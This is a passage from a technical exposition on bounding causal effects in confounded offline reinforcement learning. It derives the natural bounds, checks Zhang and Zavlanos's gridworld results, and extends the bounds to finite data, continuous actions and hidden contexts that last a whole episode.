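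Other constraints leave the bounds unchanged. In trials with imperfect compliance, researchers often assume that assignment moves every patient's choice of treatment in the same direction, if at all. Balke and Pearl showed for two treatments and two outcomes that this assumption does not narrow the bounds on average effects if it fits the data. Shaikh and Vytlacil (2024), in *On the Identifying Power of Monotonicity*, proved the same for any finite number of treatments and outcomes.

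*Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) also replaces much larger programs with simple formulas, in the related problem of bounding counterfactual transition probabilities. These probabilities describe where an agent would have gone on a particular occasion if it had acted differently. The formulas require that there is no hidden context and that the ordinary transition probabilities are known, so they do not solve the learner's problem.

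A linear program of this kind cannot use knowledge of how common each context is, because response types merge contexts and discard their individual frequencies. For example, a hospital may withhold its patients' blood types even though it is known how common each type is. To use such frequencies, Gong, You and Zhang (2023) keep the context u as an explicit variable in *Transfer Learning with Partially Observable Offline Data via Causal Bounds*. The effect of an action then depends on P(r | a, u), a ratio of unknown probabilities, so the objective is no longer linear. A solver can therefore stop at a local optimum that makes the interval too narrow.

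Gong and colleagues draw many models that fit the data and record the smallest and largest effects. When they drew each unknown from its own exact range, independently of the others, only 0.3% of the draws were valid models. They therefore draw the unknowns one at a time and solve a new linear program before each draw to find the values still allowed, which makes every draw valid.

How much the learner gains from knowing the context frequencies depends on what they are. For the move up from [0,2], suppose the learner also knows that there are only two contexts and that any remaining luck is independent of the demonstrator's choice. Direct calculation shows that if the contexts were equally common, knowing the frequencies would narrow the interval from 0.10–0.88 to 0.23–0.73. With the actual frequencies of 20% and 80%, the interval would not narrow.

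## The bounds in closed form and how tight they are

The linear programs for rewards and transitions can have thousands of unknowns, but their solutions depend on only two numbers from the log. One is the propensity, the share of visits on which the demonstrator took the action. The other is, for transitions, how often the outcome followed the action or, for rewards, the mean reward on those visits.

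### Solving the programs

In the program for transitions, the objective adds up the probability of every class of visits on which action a would lead to s′, whatever the demonstrator did. We can separate the visits on which the demonstrator took a from the rest:

P(s′ | s, do(a)) = Σⱼ q_aj + Σ_{i≠a} Σⱼ q_ij

where j runs over S(s′, a) in both sums. The data constraints fix the first sum at P(s′, a | s), the joint frequency of taking a and reaching s′.

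The second sum covers visits on which the demonstrator took some other action i. For these visits the log fixes the entry for i in the list of outcomes, but the entry for a can be anything, because the response types include every combination of entries. If a would have led elsewhere on all of these visits, the sum is zero. If a would have led to s′ on all of them, the sum is their total share, 1 − P(a | s). The solution is therefore

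P(s′, a | s) ≤ P(s′ | s, do(a)) ≤ P(s′, a | s) + 1 − P(a | s).

The same argument works for rewards. On visits where the demonstrator did something else, action a could have earned anything from the lowest possible reward, r_min, to the highest, r_max. The expected reward E[r | s, do(a)] therefore lies between

P(a | s) E[r | s, a] + (1 − P(a | s)) r_min

and

P(a | s) E[r | s, a] + (1 − P(a | s)) r_max.

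In the running example, the demonstrator visits [0,2] 1,000 times, tries "up" 220 times and succeeds 102 times. The success rate of "up" over all 1,000 visits would be 0.102 if it had failed on each of the other 780, and 0.882 if it had succeeded on each of them. The interval is therefore [0.102, 0.882], as Zhang and Zavlanos found with the program.

Under the true model, "up" would have worked on 42 of the 60 visits with u = 0 and 36 of the 720 visits with u = 1 where the demonstrator avoided it. That makes 78 successes in 780 visits, or 10%, and a true rate of (102 + 78) / 1,000 = 0.18. The true rate is near the lower bound because this demonstrator mostly avoids "up" when it is likely to fail. The upper bound would be the true rate only if "up" was certain to work on all 780 of those visits. Avoiding it then would be strange behaviour for an expert, but ruling that out requires an assumption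 about the demonstrator's competence, and the bounds are derived without one.

The formula is much older than its use in reinforcement learning. The biostatistician James Robins published bounds of this kind in 1989, in work on AIDS treatment trials, and Manski published them for treatment effects in 1990. Bareinboim and colleagues call them the natural bounds. The bounds Zhang and Bareinboim derived for two slot machines are a special case. The general version for Markov decision processes appears in two papers from 2024, Zhang and Bareinboim's *Eligibility Traces for Confounding Robust Off-Policy Evaluation* and Ruan, Zhang and colleagues' *Causal Imitation for Markov Decision Processes*.

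### The identified set as a mixture

The bounds describe one next state at a time, but a planner needs the probabilities of all of them together. The law of total probability gives the whole distribution:

P(· | s, do(a)) = P(a | s) P(· | s, a) + (1 − P(a | s)) v(·)

Here v is the distribution of next states that a would have produced on the visits to s where the demonstrator chose another action. The log determines everything on the right-hand side except v, which can be any distribution over the possible next states. The identified set therefore consists of all mixtures that put weight P(a | s) on the observed distribution and the remaining weight on an arbitrary one.

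The mixture form also shows why the bounds are sharp. For any v, we can construct a world in which the demonstrator behaves as recorded and action a would have produced v on the remaining visits. The log is the same in every such world, so no method that uses only the log can exclude any of them.

Setting v to the observed distribution P(· | s, a) makes the mixture equal to the naive estimate, so the natural bounds always contain that estimate. In the running example, the naive estimate of 0.46 is well inside the interval even though the true value is 0.18. A learner cannot use the bounds to test for confounding, because they are always consistent with there being none.

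By Molinari's test for countably many outcomes, a candidate distribution belongs to the identified set exactly when it gives every outcome at least its joint frequency in the log. From [0,2], the action "up" must move the agent up with probability at least 0.102 and down with probability at least 0.118. The remaining 0.78 can be divided among the outcomes in any way. The upper bounds follow from the lower ones because the probabilities must sum to one.

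A planner has to require the transition probabilities to sum to one. The upper bounds for moving up and moving down are 0.882 and 0.898. Each is possible separately, but not both together, because they add up to 1.78. Zhang and Zavlanos impose this condition when they plan with the intervals, so for a single state and action, their set of permitted transition models is exactly the identified set.

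With a continuous reward, bounds that are sharp at each threshold can together allow impossible distributions. In an example from Molinari, two thirds of the outcomes are observed and are spread evenly between 0 and 3, so at least 2/9 of all outcomes must lie between 1 and 2. The reasoning above gives sharp bounds on the share of outcomes below each threshold, but Molinari constructs a distribution that satisfies all of these bounds and puts only 1/9 of the outcomes between 1 and 2. To exclude such distributions, the learner has to check every range of rewards as well as every threshold. This matters only if the learner needs the whole distribution, for instance to limit the risk of a moderate loss. The bounds on the expected reward remain sharp.

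### What determines the width

The bounds on a transition probability have width 1 − P(a | s), and those on an expected reward have width (r_max − r_min)(1 − P(a | s)). The transition bounds are therefore 0.1 wide when the demonstrator took action a on 90% of its visits to state s.

Because the propensities at a state sum to one, the demonstrator can make one interval narrower only by making others wider. With four actions, the widths of the transition intervals always add up to 3. If the demonstrator chooses evenly, each interval has width 0.75. If it takes one action 70% of the time and each of the others 10%, the interval for the first action has width 0.3 and the other three have width 0.9.

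The average width across actions is 1 − 1/|A|, which is a serious limitation when there are many actions. For a car with 100 steering angles, the average width is 0.99. If the demonstrator never took a particular action, the interval for that action is the entire range from 0 to 1.

The actual strength of the confounding does not affect the interval's width. The naive estimate for entering the red goal from [0,3] is unconfounded and exactly right, but the interval still runs from 0.54 to 3.84 because the learner cannot tell from the log that the demonstrator ignored the context there.

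For rewards, the width also depends on the assumed range, which cannot be fully determined from the log. If a demonstrator always avoids an action when it would be disastrous, the log contains no record of the disaster. When the robot enters the red goal from [1,4], the propensity is 0.22, and the product of the propensity and the mean reward is 0.792. With a highest possible reward of 10, the upper end is 0.792 + 0.78 × 10, or about 8.6. If the highest possible reward were 100, the upper end would be about 78.8 with the same data.

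If the reward has a lowest value but no highest one, only the lower bound on the mean is informative. If it has neither, the mean has no bounds. The median can still have bounds, because a few extreme rewards barely change it. Molinari's formulas for quantiles give finite lower and upper bounds whenever the demonstrator took the action on more than half of its visits. If the propensity is 0.7, the median reward of the action lies between the 29th and 71st percentiles of the recorded rewards.

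### Recomputing the published tables

The closed form makes it easy to check the intervals that Zhang and Zavlanos report. The table below compares their intervals with those recalculated from the demonstrator's policy as they state it. The reward range is −1 to 10 for the red goal and −1 to 5 for the green goal.

| Quantity | True value | Published naive estimate | Published bounds | Recalculated naive estimate | Recalculated bounds |
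|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for entering red from [0,3] | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.54 to 3.84 | 1.2 | 0.54 to 3.84 |
| Reward for entering red from [1,4] | 1.2 | 3.6 | 0.01 to 8.59 | 3.6 | 0.01 to 8.59 |
| Reward for entering green from [3,4] | 3.2 | 1.89 | −0.36 to 4.32 | 3.70 | 1.72 to 4.24 |
| Reward for entering green from [4,3] | 3.2 | 3.2 | 1.94 to 3.74 | 3.2 | 1.94 to 3.74 |
| Chance that "up" succeeds at [0,2] | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.102 to 0.882 | 0.46 | 0.102 to 0.882 |
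| Chance that "up" succeeds at [4,2] | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.12 to 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.456 to 0.876 |

Four of the six rows agree. The other two, for moving right from [3,4] and moving up from [4,2], agree only if we swap the demonstrator's action probabilities between the contexts, so that it takes these actions with probability 0.7 when u = 0 and 0.1 when u = 1.

The error is more likely to be in the calculation than in the description of the policy. With the swapped probabilities, the demonstrator would usually enter the green goal from [3,4] when u = 0, even though red gives the higher reward in that context. This would contradict the paper's assumption that the demonstrator behaves optimally.

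The correction tightens the bounds. The stated policy gives both actions a propensity of 0.58 instead of 0.22, because u = 1 is the common context. The interval at [4,2] is therefore 0.42 wide instead of 0.78. For both actions, the published interval contains the recalculated one and both contain the true value, so the published bounds are valid but looser than necessary.

The correction also casts doubt on the claim that naive planning fails in the reward experiment, because the highest naive estimate for green (3.70) now exceeds the highest for red (3.6). Whether the naive planner goes to the wrong goal then depends on how far away the goals are.

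We can work out when it would. In this experiment the robot's moves are deterministic, each ordinary move costs 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. A plan that makes n ordinary moves and then enters a goal with expected reward r has the value

−10 + 0.9ⁿ (10 + r).

Zhang and Zavlanos measure performance from the cell [2,0]. Without walls, all four cells next to the goals are five moves away. The naive planner would correctly choose green and would overestimate green's return only slightly (−1.9 instead of −2.2).

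Walls can lengthen the route between two cells on a grid, but only by an even number of moves. The naive planner chooses the wrong goal in only one of the possible cases, when [1,4] and [4,3] are tied as the nearest of the four cells and [3,4] is further away. It then compares 3.6 for red with 3.2 for green and chooses red. It also chooses red if the walls put red at least two moves nearer than green, but so would a planner that knew the true model.

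The claim about the reward experiment therefore needs rechecking against the map.

### Why the bounds cannot show that one action is better

A learner can discard an action as certainly worse than another if the upper end of its interval is below the lower end of the other's. With the natural bounds, this never happens between two actions at the same state that have the same range of possible rewards.

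To prove this, rescale the rewards so that they run from 0 to 1. The lower end for action a is P(a | s) E[r | s, a], which is at most P(a | s). The upper end for action b is P(b | s) E[r | s, b] + 1 − P(b | s), which is at least 1 − P(b | s). The demonstrator takes only one action per visit, so P(a | s) + P(b | s) is at most 1. It follows that

lower end for a ≤ P(a | s) ≤ 1 − P(b | s) ≤ upper end for b.

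The reward of a can also be at its lower bound while the reward of b is at its upper bound. This happens if a would have earned the lowest possible reward whenever the demonstrator avoided it, and b would have earned the highest possible reward whenever the demonstrator avoided b. Some model consistent with the log therefore makes b at least as good as a, however high the logged rewards of a are.

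The two ends can coincide only if the demonstrator took no actions other than a and b, and received the highest possible reward every time it took a and the lowest every time it took b. The learner then knows that a is at least as good as b, but the two could still be equal.

Economists state this result for the difference between two treatments. Molinari shows that the interval for the difference is at least as wide as the range of outcomes and always contains zero. *Locally Asymptotically Minimax Statistical Treatment Rules Under Partial Identification* (2023) notes that with only two treatments and outcomes between 0 and 1, the interval's width is exactly one whatever the data.

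The interval for the left slot machine is 0.03 to 0.73 and the interval for the right is 0.21 to 0.51, so the advantage of left over right could be anything from −0.48 to 0.52. The learner knew before seeing any data that it was between −1 and 1, so a thousand recorded plays have only halved the range.

The assumption of a common range is essential. Zhang and Zavlanos specify in advance that ordinary moves always earn −1, so the learner can infer that entering the red goal from [0,3], which earns at least 0.54 on average, has the higher immediate reward. The natural bounds alone would have given wide intervals for the other moves.

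The result also does not apply to actions at different states, because their propensities can add up to more than one. Suppose the demonstrator moves up on 90% of its visits to each of two cells, and always earns 1 in the first and 0 in the second. The expected reward of "up" is then at least 0.9 in the first cell and at most 0.1 in the second. The learner can tell that moving up is better in the first cell than in the second, but not whether "up" is the best action in either.

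### Why knowing another action's effect does not narrow the interval

In the slot machine example, knowing the true effect of one action m did not tighten the bounds for another action a. We can use the mixture form to prove that this holds for any two actions.

Write the effects of the two actions as mixtures with unknown parts v_a and v_m. Knowing the effect of m determines v_m, unless the demonstrator always took m, in which case v_m plays no role. Now choose any distribution at all for v_a. We can construct a world that fits the log, the known effect of m and this choice of v_a as follows:

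1. On each visit, the demonstrator takes the action and receives the outcome with the frequencies in the log.
2. If the action was not m, draw the outcome that m would have had from v_m.
3. If the action was not a, draw the outcome that a would have had from v_a, independently of the previous draw.
4. Fill in the outcomes of any remaining actions in any way.

Each visit now has a complete response type. The first step reproduces the log frequencies, and the second gives the correct effect of m. The effect of a is the mixture with v_a, which we were free to choose, so every value in the original interval for a is still possible.

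The proof also holds if the learner knows the true effects of all the other actions. It relies on coupling the outcomes of different actions freely, which is possible because each visit reveals the outcome of only one action. The joint identified set is therefore the Cartesian product of the separate sets, so it contains every combination of permitted effects for the different actions.

*A General Approach to Relaxing Unconfoundedness* (2025) makes this freedom explicit for two treatments. Its identified set for the joint distribution of their outcomes ranges over both the separate outcome distributions and the copulas, which are the functions that join them.

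Knowing one effect can narrow the interval for another if the learner also assumes a connection between them. *Partial identification and unmeasured confounding with multiple treatments and multiple outcomes* (2023) uses a model of the hidden variables that links the biases of different effects, so their worst cases cannot all occur at once. Fixing the bias of one effect can then make the interval for another much shorter and move its centre. Zhang and Zavlanos's program has no such connection, and knowing the effect for m does not add one.

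Knowing one action's effect can still help the learner choose between the actions. If the learner tests the left slot machine and finds a success rate of 0.66, the interval for the right machine remains 0.21 to 0.51. But 0.66 is above that interval, so the learner knows that left is better without playing the right machine. Testing the right machine first would not have shown which machine is better, because its true rate of 0.36 lies inside the interval for left.

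## Estimating the bounds from finite and continuous data

The bounds so far require the learner to know the observational distribution exactly. Zhang and Zavlanos also assume this knowledge, reasoning that the frequencies in a long enough log approach the true probabilities. But real logs are finite and often contain continuous variables, such as positions, steering angles or travel times.

### Sampling error and identification width

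The learner can estimate both ends of a transition interval by counting visits to the state. The lower end is the fraction of visits in which the demonstrator takes action a and the next state is s′. The upper end is one minus the fraction in which the demonstrator takes a and the next state is not s′.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits how far such a frequency is likely to be from the true probability. With n independent visits, the frequency exceeds the probability by more than ε with a chance of at most exp(−2nε²), and the same limit holds for falling short. Suppose we move each end of the estimated interval outwards by

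ε = √( ln(2/δ) / 2n ).

The widened interval contains the true effect with probability at least 1 − δ. The table applies this to the move up from [0,2] with δ = 0.05, assuming the frequencies in the logs equal the true probabilities.

| Visits to [0,2] | Margin at each end | Widened interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.136 | 0 to 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.043 | 0.059 to 0.925 | 0.87 |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.088 to 0.896 | 0.81 |
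| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.101 to 0.883 | 0.78 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.102 to 0.882 | 0.78 |

Increasing the number of visits from a thousand to a million reduces the width by less than a tenth, and no amount of data reduces the remaining 0.78. Hoeffding's inequality is also conservative. The usual normal approximation gives a smaller margin, about 0.02 with 1,000 visits.

For a rare action, the bounds have much less sampling error than the naive estimate. If the demonstrator tried an action on 10 of 1,000 visits and succeeded 5 times, the naive estimate is 0.5 with a margin of about 0.3. The bounds are 0.005 and 0.995, each with a margin of about 0.004. Although the bounds are estimated precisely, the interval between them rules out almost no possible values.

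A planner needs all of its intervals to contain the true values at the same time. The five-by-five grid, with four actions and at most four next cells per action, has up to 400 transition intervals and so up to 800 endpoints. With 1,000 visits per cell, dividing the 5% risk among all the endpoints raises the margin from 0.043 to 0.070, which is still small compared with most of the interval widths.

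These margins assume that visits are independent, which is reasonable when every step has a fresh context. If a context lasted for a whole episode, several visits in that episode would provide less information than the same number of independent visits.

### Continuous rewards need no bins

The linear program for rewards requires a finite list of reward levels, but the closed form requires only a mean and a range. To estimate the lower end, the learner keeps the recorded reward on visits where the demonstrator took action a, substitutes r_min on all other visits, and averages the results. Substituting r_max gives the upper end. Hoeffding's inequality applies to both averages, with the margin multiplied by the reward range. For entering the red goal from [1,4], the interval is 8.58 wide. The reward range there is 11, so the margin with 1,000 visits is at most 0.47.

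Binning the rewards can make the bounds invalid. Suppose the rewards vary continuously from −1 to 10, and an analyst divides them into ten equal bins and represents each bin by its midpoint. The lowest reward in the program is then −0.45 and the highest is 9.45. With a propensity of 0.22, the interval is too narrow by 0.86, which is a tenth of its correct width. If binning is unavoidable, using the bottom edge of each bin for the lower bound and the top edge for the upper bound keeps the bounds valid.

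### Bounds from a numerical search

Some bounds have no closed form. Gong and colleagues use known context frequencies to tighten the interval, and they have to search for its endpoints numerically. To allow for sampling error, they let every estimated probability vary within a margin around its estimate, so the search covers every model that fits any distribution within those margins. In a numerical test, the bounds converged steadily to those for exact probabilities as the margins shrank from 0.1 towards zero.

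They treat continuous variables similarly, dividing them into bins and giving each bin a margin that depends on how much the probability density varies inside it. They leave open whether the binned bounds converge to the true continuous bounds as the bins shrink.

The search has an error in the opposite direction. A finite number of randomly drawn models can miss the extreme effects but can't go beyond them, so with exact inputs the reported interval tends to be too narrow. Gong and colleagues prove that this error vanishes as the number of draws grows, if the draws can land near any compatible model.

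Their example shows a small error of this kind. It has two actions, two rewards, a recorded context with two values, and a hidden context u that equals 1 in 10% of cases. After 20,000 draws, the interval for the first action was 0.352 to 0.471. However, a compatible model found by direct calculation has an effect of 0.475, just above that interval. In that model, the source agent took the second action in nearly all cases with u = 1, and the first action would always have succeeded in those cases. Random draws rarely produce such an extreme model.

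### Merging states can create a hidden context

A robot with a continuous position may never visit the same state twice, so the learner has to merge nearby positions into cells. If merging removes a detail that the demonstrator acted on, that detail becomes a hidden context.

Suppose a cell has a smooth half and a rough half, and the demonstrator can tell them apart. There is no other hidden context. The action "up" succeeds 90% of the time on the smooth half and 20% on the rough half.

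| Part of the cell | Visits | Attempts at "up" | Successes | Naive estimate | True rate | Natural bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth half | 500 | 400 | 360 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.72 to 0.92 |
| Rough half | 500 | 100 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.04 to 0.84 |
| Whole cell | 1,000 | 500 | 380 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.38 to 0.88 |

The naive estimate is correct in each half of the cell but 0.21 too high for the whole cell. The natural bounds for the whole cell contain the true rate of 0.55.

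However, that rate assumes that the learner arrives in the two halves equally often, as the demonstrator did. If the learner arrives in the rough half on 90% of its visits, "up" succeeds only 27% of the time, which is below the lower bound of 0.38. This happens because the learner's position within a cell depends on how it got there, whereas a one-step context has the same frequencies whichever agent is acting.

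The learner can avoid this error by computing bounds for each half separately, then taking the smaller lower bound and the larger upper bound. The resulting interval, from 0.04 to 0.92, holds for any mixture of the two halves.

This protection requires more data because smaller cells receive fewer visits. If the learner divides 1,000 visits equally among 100 cells, the margin in each is 0.43. Larger cells reduce the sampling error but require the learner to assume that more of the detail inside them is unimportant.

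### Continuous actions need an assumption about smoothness

A demonstrator that can steer at any angle will almost never choose exactly 12.37 degrees. That angle has zero propensity, so the natural bounds on its reward span the whole reward range. Grouping the angles into bins helps little, as in the earlier example of a car with 100 steering angles.

*Sharp Bounds on Continuous Treatment Effects under Unobserved Confounding* (Zhang, 2026) gives an example of how little can be learned from such a log. The hidden context u has mean 0 and variance 1, and the demonstrator always chooses a = −u/2. The reward is −a² + u² in one model and a² + u²/2 in another. Since u = −2a in every record, the recorded reward is 3a² in both models. But the expected reward of setting the action to a is 1 − a² in the first model and a² + 1/2 in the second, so a = 0 is the best action in the first and the worst in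 the second.

To get informative bounds, Zhang assumes that rewards have a known range. Zhang also assumes that, in any given context, the expected reward and the demonstrator's probability density over actions both change only gradually as the action changes. Visits with similar recorded actions then have a similar mix of contexts, especially where the log has many records.

Let g(a, a′) be the mean reward that action a would have earned on the visits where the demonstrator chose a′. The learner wants the average of g(a, a′) over all the demonstrator's choices a′. The log reveals g only when the two actions are equal, as the recorded mean μ(a) = g(a, a). In the simplest version of the assumptions, g changes by at most L per unit change in a and by at most C per unit change in a′. For any recorded action c, it follows that

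g(a, a′) ≤ μ(c) + L |a − c| + C |a′ − c|.

The learner chooses the c that gives the smallest value, caps the result at the highest possible reward, and averages over a′. The lower bound works the same way with the signs reversed.

In a version of the example above with a bounded context, μ(c) = 3c², L = 4 and C = 8. To bound the reward of a = −1 on visits where the demonstrator chose a′ = 1, the learner could use c = 1, which gives a bound of 11, or c = −1, which gives 19. The intermediate action c = 2/3 gives 10.67. An earlier bound by Kim and colleagues (2018) uses only the two endpoints.

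Zhang proves that using every recorded action makes the bounds sharp under the limits on g, even for actions that the demonstrator never took. The intervals were about 19% narrower than those from the earlier bound in simulations designed so that intermediate actions would help, but only 1.3% narrower in a model based on data from a stroke trial. With finitely many actions and no smoothness limits, the method reduces to the natural bounds.

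The analyst has to choose L and C in advance and can only partly check them against the log. If the chosen values are right, the recorded mean cannot change by more than L + C per unit of action, so a steeper curve would refute them. In the example, the recorded mean reaches a slope of 12 at the ends of its range, so the chosen values of 4 and 8, which sum to 12, just pass.

The check tests only the sum of L and C, but the answer may depend entirely on how that sum is divided between them. Suppose the recorded mean rose in a straight line at 12 per unit. Both L = 4 with C = 8 and L = 8 with C = 4 are consistent with this log. The inequalities imply that the true expected reward rises at exactly 4 per unit in the first case and exactly 8 per unit in the second.

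Smoothness is also a poor assumption near a cliff edge, where one more degree of steering can turn a success into a crash. The limit on the demonstrator's choices also fails if the context exactly determines the demonstrator's action, as in Zhang's example with a = −u/2. The analyst then has to assume the limit C instead of deriving it from the demonstrator's behaviour.

### Grouping whole episodes into behaviours

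*Learning without Knowing* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) clusters complete trajectories instead of computing bounds for individual states and actions. The log includes the total return of each trajectory. The K clusters represent behaviours such as cautious and aggressive driving, and the learner trains one policy to imitate each cluster.

They assume that the demonstrator's policy is a mixture of these K behaviours, with proportions that depend on the context. This turns an entire episode into a single decision, in which the demonstrator picks behaviour k and receives the return V. The natural bounds then apply with episodes in place of visits:

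P(k) E[V | k] + (1 − P(k)) V_min ≤ E[V | do(k)] ≤ P(k) E[V | k] + (1 − P(k)) V_max.

Here P(k) is the share of episodes in group k, and V_min and V_max are the lowest and highest possible returns. The method works with continuous states and actions because only the clustering and imitation steps use them. It also has few quantities to estimate. With 300 episodes, as in Liu and colleagues' driving experiment, the sampling margin is about 8% of the return range.

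The bounds cover only the K behaviours, and the learner's best policy may not be among them. More groups give the learner more options but widen the intervals on average, as more actions do.

The effect of clustering errors on the bounds follows from the formula, although Liu and colleagues do not analyse it. Let n be the number of episodes and V the return of the misassigned episode, with returns rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If the algorithm leaves out an episode that belongs to behaviour k, the lower bound falls by V/n and the upper bound rises by (1 − V)/n, so the interval widens but remains valid. If the algorithm includes an episode that does not belong, the bounds move inwards by the same amounts, and the interval may no longer contain the true value.

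For example, suppose 600 of 1,000 episodes show cautious driving, with an average return of 0.7. The correct interval is 0.42 to 0.82. If the algorithm wrongly counts 100 aggressive episodes as cautious, each with a return of 0.9, the interval becomes 0.51 to 0.81, which excludes a true value of 0.45 that the correct interval allows. If the analyst can limit the share of episodes wrongly included to 10%, moving both ends outwards by 0.1 restores a valid interval.

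Splitting one behaviour into two groups is therefore safer than merging two behaviours into one group. A driver who follows the same rule everywhere drives straight paths on a straight track and curved paths on a curved one. If an algorithm treats these as two behaviours, the intervals will be wider than necessary but still valid, as long as the learner's imitation reproduces the driver's rule.

At the other extreme, if an algorithm puts every episode in one group, P(k) is 1 and the interval shrinks to a single point, the demonstrator's average return. This wrongly implies that the learner would match the demonstrator by imitating its average behaviour.

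## Contexts that last for a whole episode

Many hidden contexts outlast a single decision. A patient with undiagnosed diabetes still has it at the next appointment, and windy weather usually lasts longer than a robot takes to reach its goal. Zhang and Zavlanos define u as a hidden context that lasts for a whole episode.

Their analysis, however, treats u as if the environment redrew it at every step. They argue that because u has a fixed distribution, averaging over it gives rewards and transition probabilities that depend only on states and actions. They also compute the demonstrator's data by weighting each context by its overall frequency P(u) at every cell of the grid. Both steps are correct when each context lasts one step, but if it lasts longer, the averaged model can give wrong predictions over several steps, and the mix of contexts at a particular cell can differ from P(u).

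### No single transition probability

Suppose a learner tries "up" from [0,2] and fails. Failure has probability 0.3 when u = 0 and 0.95 when u = 1, so by Bayes' rule the probability that u = 0 falls from 0.2 to 0.2 × 0.3 / 0.82, or about 0.073. If the context stays the same, the next attempt succeeds with probability 0.073 × 0.7 + 0.927 × 0.05, or about 0.098.

| What the learner has seen in this episode | Probability that u = 0 | Chance that the next "up" succeeds |
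|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| One failure | 0.073 | 0.098 |
| Two failures | 0.024 | 0.066 |
| One success | 0.78 | 0.56 |

The robot is in the same cell and takes the same action in every row, so the Markov property no longer holds. Bruns-Smith (2022), in *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain*, distinguishes two kinds of problem by whether this property holds. When contexts are drawn independently at each step, the recorded states form an ordinary Markov decision process whose probabilities are uncertain, whereas a context that lasts for the whole episode makes the process partially observable.

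Even when a learner collects its own data, the success rate it measures depends on how often it repeats "up" within an episode. If it tries "up" once per episode, it succeeds 18% of the time. If it repeats "up" until it succeeds, it needs 0.2/0.7 + 0.8/0.05 = 16.3 attempts on average, so only about 6% of its attempts succeed. Most of those attempts are in long runs of failure in episodes with u = 1.

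Planning with the averaged model can therefore go wrong even if the learner knows the 0.18 exactly. Trying "up" until it works and then entering the red goal had a value of −0.4 when the context was redrawn for each attempt. With a lasting context, the same plan is worth 6.6 if u = 0 and −6.1 if u = 1, which averages −3.5. Heading for the green goal is still the better plan, and its value changes only from 2.6 to 2.4.

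A learner that remembers earlier attempts can also do better than any policy that looks only at the current state. Suppose the robot has two turns at [0,2] and returns there after each one. On each turn it can try "up", which earns 1 if it succeeds, or take a safe action that always earns 0.15. A policy that considers only the state earns at most 0.18 per turn, or 0.36 in total. A learner that tries "up" first, repeats it after a success and plays safe after a failure earns

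0.18 + 0.18 × 0.56 + 0.82 × 0.15 = 0.40.

With ten turns, letting the first attempt decide the other nine earns 2.19 instead of 1.80.

There is still a best policy among those that use only the state, but solving the Bellman equation for the averaged model may not find it. Kausik, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding*, note that finding this policy is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. This is true even if the learner knows the full model for every context.

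### When the route to a state selects the context

The demonstrator knows u from the start of the episode and can choose its route accordingly. When u = 0, it heads for the red goal and passes through [0,2]. When u = 1, it prefers the green goal and has little reason to visit [0,2]. As a result, u = 0 is overrepresented in the recorded visits to [0,2].

In the extreme case, the demonstrator reaches [0,2] only when u = 0. In 1,000 visits it tries "up" 700 times and succeeds 490 times, so the natural bounds are 0.49 to 0.79. A learner that arrives in every context succeeds with probability 0.18, which is below the interval, so an algorithm that forced its estimates into these bounds could never reach the right value.

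The interval is correct for the demonstrator's own visits, on which "up" would have succeeded 70% of the time. The formula averages over P(u | s), the distribution of contexts when the demonstrator was in the state, but the learner's success rate depends on the distribution when the learner arrives there. The bounds failed for the same reason when a merged cell had a smooth half and a rough half.

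The lower bound can exceed 0.18 without extreme selection. If w is the share of the demonstrator's visits to [0,2] in which u = 0, the lower bound is 0.005 + 0.485w, which exceeds 0.18 once w is above 36%. For comparison, u = 0 in 20% of episodes.

Zhang and Zavlanos's published intervals avoid this problem only because they use P(u) at every cell. That would be right for a demonstrator that answers isolated questions about randomly paired states and contexts, which Zhang and Zavlanos mention as a use, but generally wrong for one that walks to the cell from a fixed starting point.

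The reward experiment has the same weakness, although losing the Markov property does no harm there, because the context affects only the reward for entering a goal and the robot cannot learn u before its last move. But a demonstrator that reached [0,3] only when u = 0 would record an average reward of 5.6 for entering the red goal. The bounds would then be 3.62 to 6.92, which exclude the learner's true average of 1.2.

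### Bounds for a sequence of actions

The learner can avoid this selection by starting from the beginning of the episode, before the demonstrator has chosen a route. Medical statisticians study such sequences as dynamic treatment regimes, which are rules for choosing each treatment in a series based on the patient's history so far. Bareinboim and colleagues give bounds for these sequences that hold whether the hidden context is new at each step, lasts for the episode or changes in response to earlier actions.

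Write s̄ᵢ for the states s₁, …, sᵢ and āᵢ for the actions a₁, …, aᵢ. Let P(s̄ᵢ₊₁, āᵢ) be the share of the demonstrator's episodes that begin with exactly these states and actions. The theorem concerns a learner that has carried out the actions āᵢ and has seen the states s̄ᵢ. The probability that its next state is sᵢ₊₁ satisfies

P(s̄ᵢ₊₁, āᵢ) / Γ(s̄ᵢ, āᵢ₋₁) ≤ P(sᵢ₊₁ | s̄ᵢ, do(āᵢ)) ≤ Γ(s̄ᵢ₊₁, āᵢ) / Γ(s̄ᵢ, āᵢ₋₁),

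where

Γ(s₁) = P(s₁)
Γ(s̄ᵢ₊₁, āᵢ) = Γ(s̄ᵢ, āᵢ₋₁) − [P(s̄ᵢ, āᵢ) − P(s̄ᵢ₊₁, āᵢ)].

The quantity Γ is the largest share of all episodes that could have passed through the given states if the learner's actions had replaced the demonstrator's. To compute it, we start with the share of episodes that begin in s₁. At each step, we subtract the episodes in which the demonstrator took the same actions and passed through the same states up to that point but then moved to a different state. Judging from the log alone, any remaining episode might have followed the sequence.

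The probability in the middle is the share of episodes that would reach s̄ᵢ₊₁ under the learner's actions, divided by the share that would reach s̄ᵢ. The lower bound uses the smallest numerator the log allows and the largest possible denominator. The upper bound is one minus the lower bound on the probability of moving anywhere else. With a single action, the theorem reduces to the natural bounds.

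A companion theorem covers a final outcome Y, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, after H actions. Let m be the mean of Y in the recorded episodes that match the whole history. The expected outcome for the learner is then at least

m P(s̄_H, ā_H) / Γ(s̄_H, ā_{H−1})

and at most

1 − (1 − m) P(s̄_H, ā_H) / Γ(s̄_H, ā_{H−1}).

### Two attempts to move up

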